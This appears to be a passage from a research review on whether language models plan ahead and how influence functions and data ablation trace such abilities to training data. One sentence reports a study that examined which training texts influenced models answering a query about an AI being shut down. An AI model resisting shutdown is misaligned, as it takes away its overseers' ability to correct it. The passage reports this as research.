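In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared many more models by using methods that require fewer resources. The 14 open models came from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families and had between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters. Ma and Rui tested whether a model gathers information about the coming rhyme at the line break and whether it then uses that information.

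As a control, they first trained probes on passages from the Pile, a large public corpus of general text, to predict what a model would write several tokens later. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens the probes did no better than guesses based on word frequency. In couplets, the rhyming word came eight tokens after the line break on average, yet probes at the line break predicted it far better than the control probes did at that distance. So models carry readable information about a distant word in couplets because the form constrains that word, but they don't do this in all text.

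The signal at the line break was stronger in larger models. One measure of it is the gap in accuracy between a probe at the line break and a probe one token later. In Gemma-3, this gap rose from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B. Based on probes alone, planning would seem to emerge in all three families as models grow.

The intervention gave a different result. Ma and Rui took activations from a run in which the first line ended with a different word, such as "fear" instead of "fright", and copied them into the original run. They copied activations at all layers at once, either at the last word of the line or at the line break, and measured how often the second line switched to the other rhyme.

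| Model | Switched after a change at the last word | Switched after a change at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Of the 14 models, only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. The others switched at most 7% of the time. Changing the activations at the last word is almost the same as changing the prompt, so success there shows only that the model attends to that word when it generates the rhyme.

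In Gemma-3-27B, information about the rhyme moves from the last word of the first line to the line break at around layer 30 of 62. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads. When they changed only what these heads carried from the last word to the line break, 57% of the second lines switched rhyme, compared with 63% when they replaced everything at the line break in the best single layer. Changing randomly chosen sets of heads had no effect.

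Steering, a different intervention, led to the same conclusion. It adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to push the model toward some output, in this case another rhyme. Ma and Rui tried it at the line break in three large models, and it worked only in Gemma-3-27B. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) had already shown that steering can change the rhyme, or the answer to a question, in many models. According to Ma and Rui, most of the open models in that study also kept the relevant information at the last word.

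Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between 67% and 7% is too large for this to matter much. More importantly, they checked whether the rhyme changed but not whether the words before it led up to the new one. Their result is therefore good evidence of forward planning in Gemma-3-27B, but it does not show whether the model also plans backward.

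### Planning in program code

Code gives a model more reason to plan than a couplet does, since an early choice can make the rest of a program impossible to complete correctly. Nainani and colleagues studied short Python problems with a definition close to Hanna and Ameisen's. While a model is producing one token, a feature counts as planning for a later token if it meets two criteria:

- **Future-token encoding:** the later token is among those that the feature most directly promotes.
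- **Precursor influence:** suppressing the feature at an earlier position changes the next token, changes at least one token between it and the target, and removes the target from the output.

A feature that promotes the later token but affects the output only at the last moment counts as improvisation. Precursor influence is easier to satisfy than backward planning because it requires only that the words leading up to the target change, not that they originally suited the target. A crude intervention that scrambled the model's output would pass, so the researchers excluded cases in which the altered program was nonsense. They also excluded cases in which the target had already appeared in the prompt.

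Researchers tested their method on 60 programming problems that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B solves. The results were clear for 24 of them. The model planned in 13 and improvised in 11, and it sometimes switched between the two within one program.

In one of the problems, the model has to arrange a list of digits into the largest possible number. Just before it writes its first line of code, a feature for "sort" is active. The model then writes "digits", followed by the command to sort them. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the program began with "max_num =" instead, never sorted the list and failed its tests. The model had started with "digits" because it was going to sort them.

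Nainani and colleagues also ran the base model on the 24 problems. It solved all 11 that the tuned model had solved by improvising, but only 7 of the 13 that the tuned model had solved by planning. The comparison favors the tuned model because the researchers had picked only problems it could solve, which guaranteed it a score of 100%.

The failures are more informative. On a problem about a mathematical formula, the base model had competing plans for the right continuation and a wrong one. When the researchers suppressed the wrong plan, the model wrote the correct formula. They conclude that instruction tuning improves a model's choice among plans but doesn't create the ability to plan. This conclusion fits the cases they describe, but those cases are few and come from one small model.

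### Models trained on different kinds of data

All of the models so far came from companies, which chose the training data for their own purposes. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, instead trained small transformers themselves on three kinds of data:

- sentences generated from the rules of an artificial grammar
- path-finding problems, each giving the connections of a network in random order, followed by a route from a start node to a goal
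- OpenWebText, a collection of ordinary web pages.

Path-finding requires looking ahead in a way that grammar often doesn't. Suppose a solver must get from node 1 to node 2, and the connections are 1–11, 11–8, 8–2, 1–23 and 23–7. From node 1, stepping to 11 and stepping to 23 look equally good until the solver follows each path further and finds that only 11 leads to node 2.

To measure how far ahead a model's computation reaches, the researchers compressed its activity on the prompt into one of a limited number of codes, A, and its final-layer activity at a later output token into another, B. They then calculated the mutual information between the two:

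I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

If A and B are independent, this is zero. If each has two equally likely values and they always match, it is log 2, or about 0.69. Its absolute size depends on how the compression works, so the researchers compared values only within one experiment.

For the grammar, mutual information was highest for the first token the model wrote and about a fifth as high ten tokens later. For path-finding, it stayed comparatively high along the whole route. On short problems, with two nodes between start and goal, activity on the prompt was more informative about the second of these nodes than about the first. A model that worked backwards from the goal would show this pattern, but the second node may also just be easier to determine.

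Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also built problems with two correct routes and a decoy. When a model answered with one correct route, its activity on the prompt still had 7.6 times as much mutual information with the other correct route as with the decoy. On longer problems, the ratio was only 1.45, and accuracy fell from 92% to 60%. Training models to predict several tokens at once raised accuracy on the longer problems to 85% but did not consistently change the signs of planning.

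Models of the same design thus showed different signs of planning when trained on different data. But mutual information, like a probe's accuracy, can be high even when a model isn't planning. A model that counted up in twos from various starting numbers would have high mutual information at every distance without planning anything. Similarly, the activity of any model that encodes the network's connections will carry information about later nodes. The researchers say that mutual information is not a direct measure of planning, and they did not intervene on the activity to see whether the routes changed.

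The study also does not show how far ahead web text teaches a model to plan. The researchers used the OpenWebText model mainly to test which parts of its earlier activity help predict the next token. They found that the last layers and the most recent tokens help most, though earlier text also helps somewhat.

### A map and a route in GPT-OSS-20B

In a grid, the target is a place rather than a word, which is closer to what people usually mean by a plan. Arghal and colleagues probed GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, for a map of the grid and for its next moves, and also tested how it behaves around keys and doors. The model receives the whole grid as text and writes out reasoning before each move, so the researchers could compare its activity before and after the reasoning.

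For the map, a probe predicted what was in each square from the model's activity and the square's coordinates. Before the model began reasoning, a probe with one hidden layer was right for about 70% of squares, while a linear probe was right for less than 40%. The map was imprecise, as the probe usually labelled the goal's square correctly but also labelled many nearby squares as the goal. Its best guess for the goal's location was on average less than two steps from the true one, even in the largest grids, which were 15 squares wide.

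For the route, another probe had to predict the next ten moves all at once, so that it couldn't use one guessed move to work out the next. These are the shares of cases in which it got the opening moves exactly right:

| Moves predicted | Random guessing | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First move | 25% | 41.5% | 66.5% |
| First five moves | 0.1% | 7.3% | Lower than before reasoning |

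Activity after the reasoning predicted the first four moves better than activity before it did, but the earlier activity was better at predicting longer stretches. The map's accuracy also fell from 75% to 60% during the reasoning. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model moves from representing its surroundings to choosing its next action.

The figures for five moves are above chance but low, and chance is a weak baseline. Routes often continue in one direction, so a probe that always predicted the move "right" would also beat the 0.1% expected from random guessing.

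The researchers then checked the model's mistakes against its internal map, as recovered by the probe. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the recovered map. They take this as a sign that many of the failures come from a poor map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. However, some of these matches would happen by chance. Where there are few walls, two of the four possible moves often lead closer to any given square, so many mistakes would count as right even on a wrong map. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the recovered map.

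Preliminary interventions gave little support to the probe results. The researchers replaced the model's activations with ones from a grid in which the goal or the agent had moved. Changing a single layer had no effect at the tokens where the probes had worked. The model's choices shifted only when the researchers changed every layer at once, either at the tokens describing the grid or at the token just before the move. The first of these is nearly the same as giving the model a different grid. Probes can read the map and the route from the model's activations, but it is still unknown whether the model uses them to choose its moves.

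### What these tests can say about where planning comes from

Some planning doesn't depend on post-training. In Hanna and Ameisen's article task, the base versions of Qwen-3 did slightly better than the instruction-tuned versions at choosing "an". Nainani and colleagues also found planning in a base model. Models can therefore learn to plan over short distances just by predicting the next token, although some of that learning may happen during midtraining.

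Post-training can still add to a model's planning ability. On the "is" and "are" task, only the instruction-tuned Qwen-3 models learned to choose "is" reliably, even though the base models could also work out the right number. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training data explains the difference between this task and the article task. The article task resembles ordinary text, while the "is" and "are" task involves arithmetic, which instruction tuning emphasises. They didn't test this explanation by changing the data.

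They also suggest why next-token training pushes only weakly toward planning. During this training, a model always continues from the real text, not its own output. Suppose the text contains "an accountant", and a model that fails to plan gives "an" a probability of 0.2, while a model that plans gives it 0.9. The loss on that token is 1.61 for the first model and 0.11 for the second. But the first model then receives the correct "an" as input and can easily predict "accountant". If it were generating the text itself, it would probably have written "a" and had to continue from there. Reinforcement learning on a model's own output may therefore push harder toward planning, and so may training on text in which many later words depend on one early choice.

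Experiments on finished models can't identify which training documents led a model to plan. Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B differ in design, training data and size, and Ma and Rui leave open which of these explains why only one of them uses the line break. To isolate the effect of the data, researchers would need to run causal tests on models that differ only in their training data. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues controlled the data but did not intervene on the models' activity, and the researchers who did intervene used models whose training data they had not controlled.

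## How can a model's internal structure be traced back to its training data?

Researchers can use data attribution or data ablation to find out which documents led a model to learn to plan. Attribution takes much less compute and can rank individual documents, but ablation gives stronger evidence.

### Deriving the influence function

Influence functions estimate how a trained model would change if one training document were given slightly more weight in training. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017.

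Suppose the corpus has N documents, z₁ to z_N. Write θ for the list of the model's parameters and L(z, θ) for its loss on document z. Training looks for the parameters θ* that minimise the average loss, R(θ) = (1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ). Now give one document z a small extra weight ε. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, derive the effect roughly as follows:

1. Training now minimises R(θ) + ε L(z, θ). Call the new solution θ_ε.
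2. At a minimum, every slope is zero, so ∇R(θ_ε) + ε ∇L(z, θ_ε) = 0. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, a list with one slope for each parameter.
3. Because ε is tiny, θ_ε lies close to θ*, where the slopes of R were zero. Its slopes at θ_ε are therefore about H(θ_ε − θ*). H is the Hessian, a table of how much each slope changes as each parameter changes.
4. Putting this into step 2 gives θ_ε − θ* ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*), where H⁻¹ is the inverse of H.
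5. Any quantity f that depends on the parameters, such as the loss on a test text, changes by its own gradient multiplied by this shift. Dividing by ε gives the influence of z on f:

I(z, f) = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The ᵀ means we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. Adding a second copy of the document corresponds to ε = 1/N, and removing the document corresponds to ε = −1/N.

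### A model with two parameters

In an example model with only two parameters, f is the loss on a test text. The loss on the training document has gradient (1, 2), so raising the second parameter would increase it twice as fast as raising the first. The gradient of f is (2, 1). The Hessian is diag(2, 4), a table with 2 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

- Dividing the training gradient by the curvature gives (1/2, 2/4) = (0.5, 0.5).
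- Multiplying by the test gradient gives 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.5.
- With the minus sign, the influence is −1.5.

The document's gradient is twice as large for the second parameter, but the average loss also curves twice as sharply there, so both parameters move equally far.

A negative influence on a loss means that giving the document more weight lowers the loss, so the document helps. In a corpus of 1,000 documents, adding a second copy of a document with influence −1.5 would lower the test loss by about 1.5/1,000 = 0.0015, and removing the document would raise it by about as much. If f were a score where higher is better, −1.5 would mean that the document does harm. Some papers leave out the minus sign, so readers have to check which convention a paper uses.

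Real language models break the assumptions behind this formula. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and many parameter settings can fit the data equally well, in which case H has no inverse. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) replaced H with a simpler approximation and added a small constant to its diagonal, which guarantees an inverse. With these changes, the formula estimates what would happen if someone nudged the finished model toward a document while keeping its parameters and its other predictions close to where they were, rather than what would happen if the model were trained without the document from the start.

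For this reason, Grosse and colleagues expected influence functions to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits, which researchers studying planning would want to explain. However, in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), Adam and colleagues trained a transformer on two arithmetic tasks and found that influence reflected which circuit each example relied on. Influence scores can therefore be used to distinguish circuits, at least in a small model, but this doesn't establish that they can be used to explain how a circuit formed.

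### Making the calculation affordable

A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, which is too large to store or invert. Part of the solution is to divide the test gradient by the curvature once and reuse the result for every training document. In the example, the division gives (1, 0.25), and multiplying this by the gradient of the document above again gives 1.5.

EK-FAC, the method that Grosse and colleagues used, also simplifies the Hessian. It treats a model's layers as independent and approximates each layer's block of the Hessian with two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full Hessian has a trillion entries, while the two small matrices have two million in total. EK-FAC improves on the simpler K-FAC by also using real gradients to correct the estimated curvature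 along each main direction.

Grosse and colleagues studied models with up to 52 billion parameters, although they could search only a fraction of the pretraining corpus. For one query about an AI being shut down, the most influential texts for a model with 810 million parameters shared words with the query, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with it. For the largest model, the most influential texts were related to the query in meaning. When models played a role, the most influential texts were mostly examples or descriptions of similar behaviour. Grosse and colleagues took this as a sign of imitation rather than sophisticated planning. That inference isn't secure, because a model might also learn to plan from descriptions of people planning.

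TrackStar, from Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, saves effort by compressing the gradients:

1. It divides each entry of a document's gradient by that entry's typical size, so that a few large entries don't dominate.
2. A random projection shrinks the billions of entries to 65,536.
3. A correction for curvature also plays down whatever the test questions have in common, such as the wording of a template.
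4. TrackStar scales the result to length one. The score is the product of the document's list and the test question's list, and a high score means that the document helps.

The compressed gradients from step 2 don't depend on the test question, so the researchers had to calculate them only once per document. This made it possible to search a whole corpus of 160 billion tokens when working with an 8-billion-parameter model.

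"Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining" found that the text that influences a model's answer often doesn't state it. Of the methods compared, TrackStar was the best at finding documents that made the right answer more likely after one further training step on them, but BM25, an ordinary keyword search, was better at finding passages that contained the fact. Many influential passages gave only indirect support, for example by showing which names are common or what type of answer a relation calls for.

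### From outputs to internal components

All of these scores are about what a model writes. Anthropic described influence functions in 2023 as a top-down method, which starts from behaviour, and the study of circuits as a bottom-up one, and expected the two to meet eventually. Mechanistic data attribution, the method of Chen and colleagues, is an attempt to join them. It replaces the test loss with a score for one internal component and uses only that component's parameters:

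I(z) = −∇f_unit(θ)ᵀ H_unit⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here f_unit measures how well the component performs its function. Higher values are better, so a positive influence now means that a document strengthens the component.

Chen and colleagues mainly studied induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If a text mentions "Maya Okafor" and later says "Maya", an induction head attends to the word after the first "Maya" and makes "Okafor" more likely to come next. To score a head, the researchers gave the model blocks of random tokens, each repeated several times, and measured how strongly the head's own output favoured the token it should copy. They used random tokens so that memorised phrases couldn't help.

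Induction heads copy earlier words, which is different from planning later ones, but they are a sensible first test because they are among the best-understood components of language models.

### Repetitive text and induction heads in Pythia

The researchers trained the four smallest models of the open Pythia family, which have 14 to 160 million parameters. They identified the stretch of training in which the heads appear and scored every sample from it, about a million for the smallest model. They then retrained the models, either preventing the highest-scoring samples from changing the model's parameters (deletion) or inserting extra copies of them at a chosen step (duplication). The selected samples made up at most 10% of those scored, except in the duplication run for the 160-million-parameter model, where they made up about 12%.

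Deleting the selected samples weakened the heads or delayed their formation, and duplicating the samples made the heads form sooner. Deleting or adding the same number of random samples had almost no effect. A stricter control used text that matched the selected samples in repeated word pairs and triples, subject area and predictability. This text also had less effect than the selected samples, so the scores reflected more than repeated phrases.

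Many of the top samples were highly repetitive, such as LaTeX (code for typesetting mathematics), XML (a format that wraps data in labelled tags), program code, database rows and one string that repeated "Aczg". This makes sense, because copying helps a model predict such text. To test the effect of the pattern separately from the particular samples, Chen and colleagues had a language model extract templates from 2,000 top samples and write programs to generate new text from them. Adding the generated text raised the heads' scores by 10 to 16% in the four models, measured at the end of the training interval. In the largest model, templates taken from the smallest model worked better than the largest model's own templates.

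But treated and untreated models eventually reached similar scores, and the heads continued to develop when the researchers blocked 95% of the samples during the critical stretch. The data therefore affected the speed of development more than the final result. Chen and colleagues call the deleted samples necessary, which is too strong, because the models formed induction heads without them. More convincingly, they explain the final result by suggesting that the heads form once a model has gathered enough signal of the right kind, since high-scoring samples were spread evenly through training but the heads appeared suddenly. Ordinary text also supplies this signal, in a weaker form.

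If planning develops in a similar way, removing one kind of text might only delay it. A comparison at a single point in training could then make a delay look like a missing ability.

Chen and colleagues also used these experiments to study in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later parts without any change to its parameters. They measured it as the loss at the 500th token minus the average loss over the first 50, so a more negative number means better use of context. Deleting the selected samples made in-context learning worse and duplicating them made it better, matching the changes in the induction heads. They present this as direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning, but the evidence is weaker than that because they changed the data, not the heads. Repetitive text could improve both separately, and they acknowledge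 that a hidden common cause remains possible.

The method also counts only a document's direct effect on the chosen component. An induction head may depend on an earlier head that attends to the previous token, but the method would not count a document that helps the induction head by strengthening that earlier head. In the 160-million-parameter model, some induction heads weakened sharply after an intervention while others grew stronger, possibly compensating for the loss. A change in one head can therefore be a poor measure of change in the ability it supports.

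Chen and colleagues also applied the scoring to a 7-billion-parameter model, which took 384 GPU hours. They did not retrain it, so at that size they could only inspect the top-scoring samples. These included repeated templates, lists and tables of monthly figures.

### Do high-scoring documents have the relevant property?

To test influence functions properly, researchers need to know in advance which documents taught a model something. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, arranged this in three steps:

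1. They chose a property, such as the correct use of "himself" and "herself", and separated the training sentences that contained it from those that didn't.
2. They trained one model on everything and another without those sentences. They kept only test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong.
3. They checked whether the influence scores for these questions led back to the sentences they had separated out.

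The properties were four points of English grammar and a large set of facts, such as which city is the capital of Poland. The models resembled GPT-2 and learned from between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. For each question, the researchers ranked training sentences by how much more they supported the correct answer than an incorrect one. The table gives the share of the top ten sentences that had the property, for the best method in each case:

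| Property | Share of the top ten with the property |
|---|---|
| Quantities after "there are", as in "There are few cars" | Up to 86% |
| Word order in questions, and words such as "anymore" that need a negative | Up to 51% |
| "Himself" and "herself" | Up to 30% |
| Facts, in a model trained on mixed public text | Up to 35% |
| Facts, in a model trained on Wikipedia | Up to 26% |

Most of the other top sentences for grammar were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model with "The boy hurt himself", because both link a pronoun to the boy. For facts, 66% of the top sentences in the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both.

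K-FAC did best on all four points of grammar, while TrackStar did best on facts, with K-FAC close behind. GradSim, which compares gradients without correcting for curvature, was the weakest method. Keyword search found the "himself" sentences perfectly, since it only had to match the word, but in most other cases it did worse than the best influence method.

In the larger retrained models, removing the relevant sentences reduced accuracy to about chance for every point of grammar except "there are". For facts, accuracy fell by less than four percentage points. Removing one fact sometimes helped a model get another right. For instance, a model that had never learned about Warsaw could not confuse it with Prague when asked for the Czech capital.

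Sindlinger and colleagues used small models, trained each one only once, and scored a sample of the corpus. They also chose properties that plausibly depend on identifiable sentences. Planning is less likely to depend on such sentences, so its influence scores will probably be harder to interpret than those for grammar.

The choice of method may also affect which documents rank highest. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods that use gradients, a model's internal states, separate text-comparison models or shared words. Document scores agreed moderately between methods of the same type and little between methods of different types. The researchers also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time,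 and accuracy was reliably above 75% only when both methods were of the same type.

The experiments used fine-tuned models, so the methods might agree more or less when applied to pretraining. Still, if only one type of method ranks fiction highly for some ability, that is only weak evidence that the model learned the ability from fiction.

### Retraining on different data

Data ablation avoids these approximations, so it is the stronger test of whether a kind of text matters, but researchers still have to decide what to compare.

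*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between removing a document, giving it slightly more weight and replacing part of the mixture. An influence function estimates the effect of a slight change in weight. It doesn't directly predict the effect of removing a large amount of data, because the model may still learn the same thing from the documents that remain.

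In an example cited by Matlin and colleagues, Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC to look for documents that led a small Pythia model to write toxic text. Removing the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33%, but also made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores contained useful information, but they mixed toxic passages with common function words and unusual tokens in harmless text. When the researchers targeted small groups of tokens during training instead of whole documents, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its previous level.

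Ablations are rare in large models mainly because they take so much compute. Testing eight kinds of text by removing each one separately takes nine training runs, including one with the full mixture. Removing every pair as well, in case two kinds can substitute for each other, adds 28. Running everything with three random seeds brings the total to 111. Chang and colleagues considered even simple removal tests infeasible at the scale of full pretraining. Researchers can save compute by using smaller models or, like the Olmo team, by continuing to train an existing one.

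Every ablation also changes more than one thing. Imagine a corpus of 100 billion tokens, 5 billion of which are fiction. A researcher who wants to know what fiction contributes has several options:

| Change to the data | What else changes |
|---|---|
| Remove the fiction and train on 95 billion tokens | The model gets less training |
| Remove it and repeat 5 billion of the other tokens | Some text appears twice |
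| Replace it with 5 billion tokens of encyclopedia articles | The model sees more facts |
| Rewrite each story as a plain report | Wording, style and probably length |

The first option changes both the amount of fiction and the total amount of data, so it can't separate their effects. The second and third keep the total fixed, but their results depend on what text replaces the fiction. If the model trained on extra encyclopedia articles is worse at tracking false beliefs, then fiction taught this skill better than encyclopedia articles did, but it may not teach it better than, say, letters or court transcripts would. Replacing the fiction with a different kind of text in each of several runs would help to settle this.

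Format is harder to control for. Removing code takes away indentation, brackets and long stretches of repetition along with programs that have a purpose. The Pythia results show that repetition alone can affect how quickly a useful component forms. A drop in planning after removing code could therefore come from the model learning to copy more slowly. A better control would keep the format but break the link between early and late steps, for instance by swapping parts between programs.

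Length causes a similar problem. Novels are much longer than most web pages, so removing them also removes many chances to learn connections between distant words. Cutting all documents to the same length would control for this, but it would also remove the long plots that might make novels valuable.

Length also distorts influence scores. Chang and colleagues found that longer passages tend to have larger gradients, which is one reason to scale every gradient to the same size. But scaling can favour very short texts. In the Wikipedia model, 22% of the top sentences for facts were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to the scaling, which gives a single name more weight when the sentence contains little else.

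A convincing ablation would replace the removed text with text of the same amount, format and length, try more than one replacement, and measure the models at several points in training. It would also test the effect of adding the text, because removing it may have no effect if the model can learn the same thing from other documents.

### Has anyone traced a planning circuit?

As of late 2026, no published attribution study appears to have targeted a planning circuit. Researchers have traced answers to reasoning problems and to questions about social situations, but those studies targeted the model's output rather than its internal structure. Chen and colleagues studied attention heads inside models and, in a preliminary test, features for things like LaTeX and line breaks.

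The tools for such a study mostly exist. *Concept Influence* (Kowal et al., 2026) replaces the test loss with the activity of a chosen direction inside the model, which could be a probe or a feature. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) point out that the method of Chen and colleagues works best when researchers already understand the component. They had no known circuit for refusals of harmful requests, so they fitted a simple formula to 75 features and traced changes in the formula. On a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, the formula predicted refusals with 69.6% accuracy, hardly better than the 68.0% from always giving the more common answer. Another limitation is that the study covered fine-tuning, not pretraining.

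The natural target for planning is the circuit that Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen-3, where features for "accountant" lead the model to write "an" before the word. A researcher could score training documents by how much they strengthen these features, then retrain with and without the top documents and check whether the model still chooses the right article. But when Hanna and Ameisen boosted the planning features, the models often wrote the planned word and seldom put the matching article before it, so a score based on the word alone could favour documents that teach the model about accountants without teaching it to choose the article that fits.

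Model size is a bigger obstacle, because the circuit works reliably only in the 14-billion-parameter model, while Chen and colleagues used retraining to confirm their scores only in models almost 90 times smaller. Qwen's developer also hasn't released the pretraining corpus, so outside researchers can't score its documents. They would first have to find a similar circuit in a model with open data, preferably one small enough to train many times.

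## Do factual records and worked procedures teach different things?

An encyclopedia entry gives the height of Mount Everest, while a page of solved exercises shows how to get from a question to an answer. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) asked whether models learn differently from these two kinds of text. They used EK-FAC influence functions to identify the pretraining documents that influenced models' answers to factual and mathematical questions.

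### The search for influential documents

The study covered two Command R models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, trained on the same data. Scoring a whole pretraining corpus for one question takes about as much computation as pretraining itself, so the researchers sampled 5 million 512-token passages evenly from across training.

Each model answered 40 factual questions, half of them correctly, and 40 mathematical ones, for which it wrote out its steps. The mathematical questions covered two-step arithmetic (7B model only), the slope of a line through two points (both models) and equations such as 5x + 21 = 91 (35B only). For each model, the researchers chose problem types that it solved at least 80% of the time.

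A passage's score estimates how much it raises the log-probability of the model's whole answer. To compare long answers with short ones, Ruis and colleagues divided the score by −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the answer. If p is e⁻²⁰, for example, a passage that raises the log-probability by 1 scores 1/20 = 0.05.

They then checked whether the answer appeared in the 500 most influential passages for each question, the top 0.01%. For mathematical questions, they also counted cases where separate passages together gave the results of all the steps.

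| Questions with the answer in the top 500 passages | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical | 7.4% | 0% |

The factual figure is lower for the 35B model, probably because its questions were more obscure, such as what year the Beinecke Library opened.

A further search found many of the mathematical answers elsewhere in the sample. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, at least one passage outside the top 500 gave the result of a step. In the search for the 7B model, 35 of the 73 passages that answered a factual question ranked in the top 0.02% for that question, compared with 9 of the 43 that gave the result of a mathematical step.

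### Mount Everest and (5 − 3) × 12

When the 7B model answered a question about the world's tallest mountain, the most influential passage was a list of trivia questions that included the question and its answer. The passages ranked fourth, sixth and seventh also contained the answer. The trivia list was in the top ten for 4 of the 40 factual questions, partly because it also answered one about the largest ocean. A pest-control company's page on house flies ranked sixth for a question about the name of a housefly's larva, which the page gives as "maggot", and was never in the top ten for any other question.

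For (5 − 3) × 12, the model wrote that 5 − 3 = 2 and 2 × 12 = 24. The second most influential passage was a practice sheet on the order of operations. One of its solutions includes 5 − 3 as a step, but the sheet was also in the top ten for 10 other arithmetic questions, which used different numbers. A passage that merely contains the right sum can matter much less. For (5 + 4) × 2, a list of number puzzles that included 4 + 5 = 9 ranked only 2,140th.

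The slope questions showed the same pattern. Passages that explained the method, as a formula or a short program, were in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 questions in the 7B model and all 20 in the 35B model.

### Why one procedure can serve many questions

A model that learns the formula for the slope of a line can predict far more text than a model that memorises individual slopes. The slope of a line through (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) is (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁). If the coordinates are whole numbers from 1 to 99, there are 99⁴, or about 96 million, ways to choose them. The formula covers all of them except those where x₁ = x₂, while a record of a single slope covers only one. The heights of mountains have to be memorised one by one, because nobody can work out the height of Everest from the height of K2.

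In the influence formula, a given passage's score changes from one question to the next only because the gradient for the answer changes. If a model uses the same parameters in the same way to answer two questions, the two gradients point in nearly the same direction, and passages that help with one question also help with the other. The correlation between the two sets of scores is therefore a rough measure of how much computation the questions share.

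In the 7B model, Ruis and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.32 between the scores for different slope questions and 0.06 between those for different factual questions. They also wrote control questions that looked mathematical but stated the answer, such as one that gives a line's slope as −22 and then asks for the slope. The scores for this slope control had an average correlation of only 0.05 with those for real slope questions.

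Some of the correlation comes from layout. Two slope answers that the 35B model wrote in identical steps had a correlation of 0.89, while two from the 7B model with different line breaks had one of 0.55, even though both gave −22. For linear equations, only 34 of 190 pairs had a higher correlation than the best match between an equation and a different kind of question, and the researchers concluded that superficial features explain most of the similarity. For slopes in the 35B model, 138 of 190 pairs passed the same test, which is much stronger evidence of a shared procedure.

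The title's claim that procedural knowledge "drives" reasoning goes further than the evidence, because the researchers tested removing influential examples only in fine-tuning and did not retrain either model without the influential pretraining passages. After they removed the 2,000 highest-scoring of 8,000 fine-tuning examples, a 7B model answered 38% of reading questions correctly, compared with 57% after random removal. The sample of pretraining passages might also have missed rare ones that matter more, though Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for such simple math problems. Most of the top passages were clearly relevant, but the top passage for one slope question in the 35B model described a lunar eclipse in 1946.

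These results concern planning only indirectly. The slope formula fixes every step and its order, so a model can write the next step without choosing between alternatives or representing later steps. The study also traced the text of the answers, not any plan inside the model. Procedures can supply the steps that a plan combines. In Maya's case, the plan is to search the coat before the sofa, and searching a coat is one of the procedures it uses.

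### Retraining without worked examples or basic sums

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, went on to test removal during pretraining, though with much smaller models. They trained models with 86 and 152 million parameters from scratch on a mixture that was half web text and half arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four formats:

- worked examples, which list the starting number, the operations and each intermediate result
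- primitive facts, such as 88 × 2 = 176
- verbal procedures, which describe a calculation in sentences
- code traces, which carry it out in lines of code, with the results as comments.

The training data included single operations and multiplication followed by addition, but never addition followed by multiplication. The test had 200 problems in this missing order, such as taking 7, adding 45 and multiplying by 3. When the larger model could solve 17 of them, the researchers continued its training several times, leaving out one format each time. As a control, they removed the same amount of data at random.

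| Data removed | Problems solved afterwards, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 148 |
| Verbal procedures | 144 |
| Code traces | 139 |
| Primitive facts | 126 |
| Worked examples | 0 |

Procedures may matter less, relative to facts, than the results first suggest, because the worked examples had the same layout as the test. Removing the verbal procedures or the code traces, which show the same kind of calculation in other layouts, made little difference. The model may therefore have needed the worked examples largely to learn how to read the problems and write the answers. The formats could also substitute for one another, since a model trained without verbal procedures still had two other kinds of worked calculation. The primitive facts were harder to replace. Without them, the model solved 22 fewer problems than the control, so even bare sums contributed something to a multi-step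 skill.

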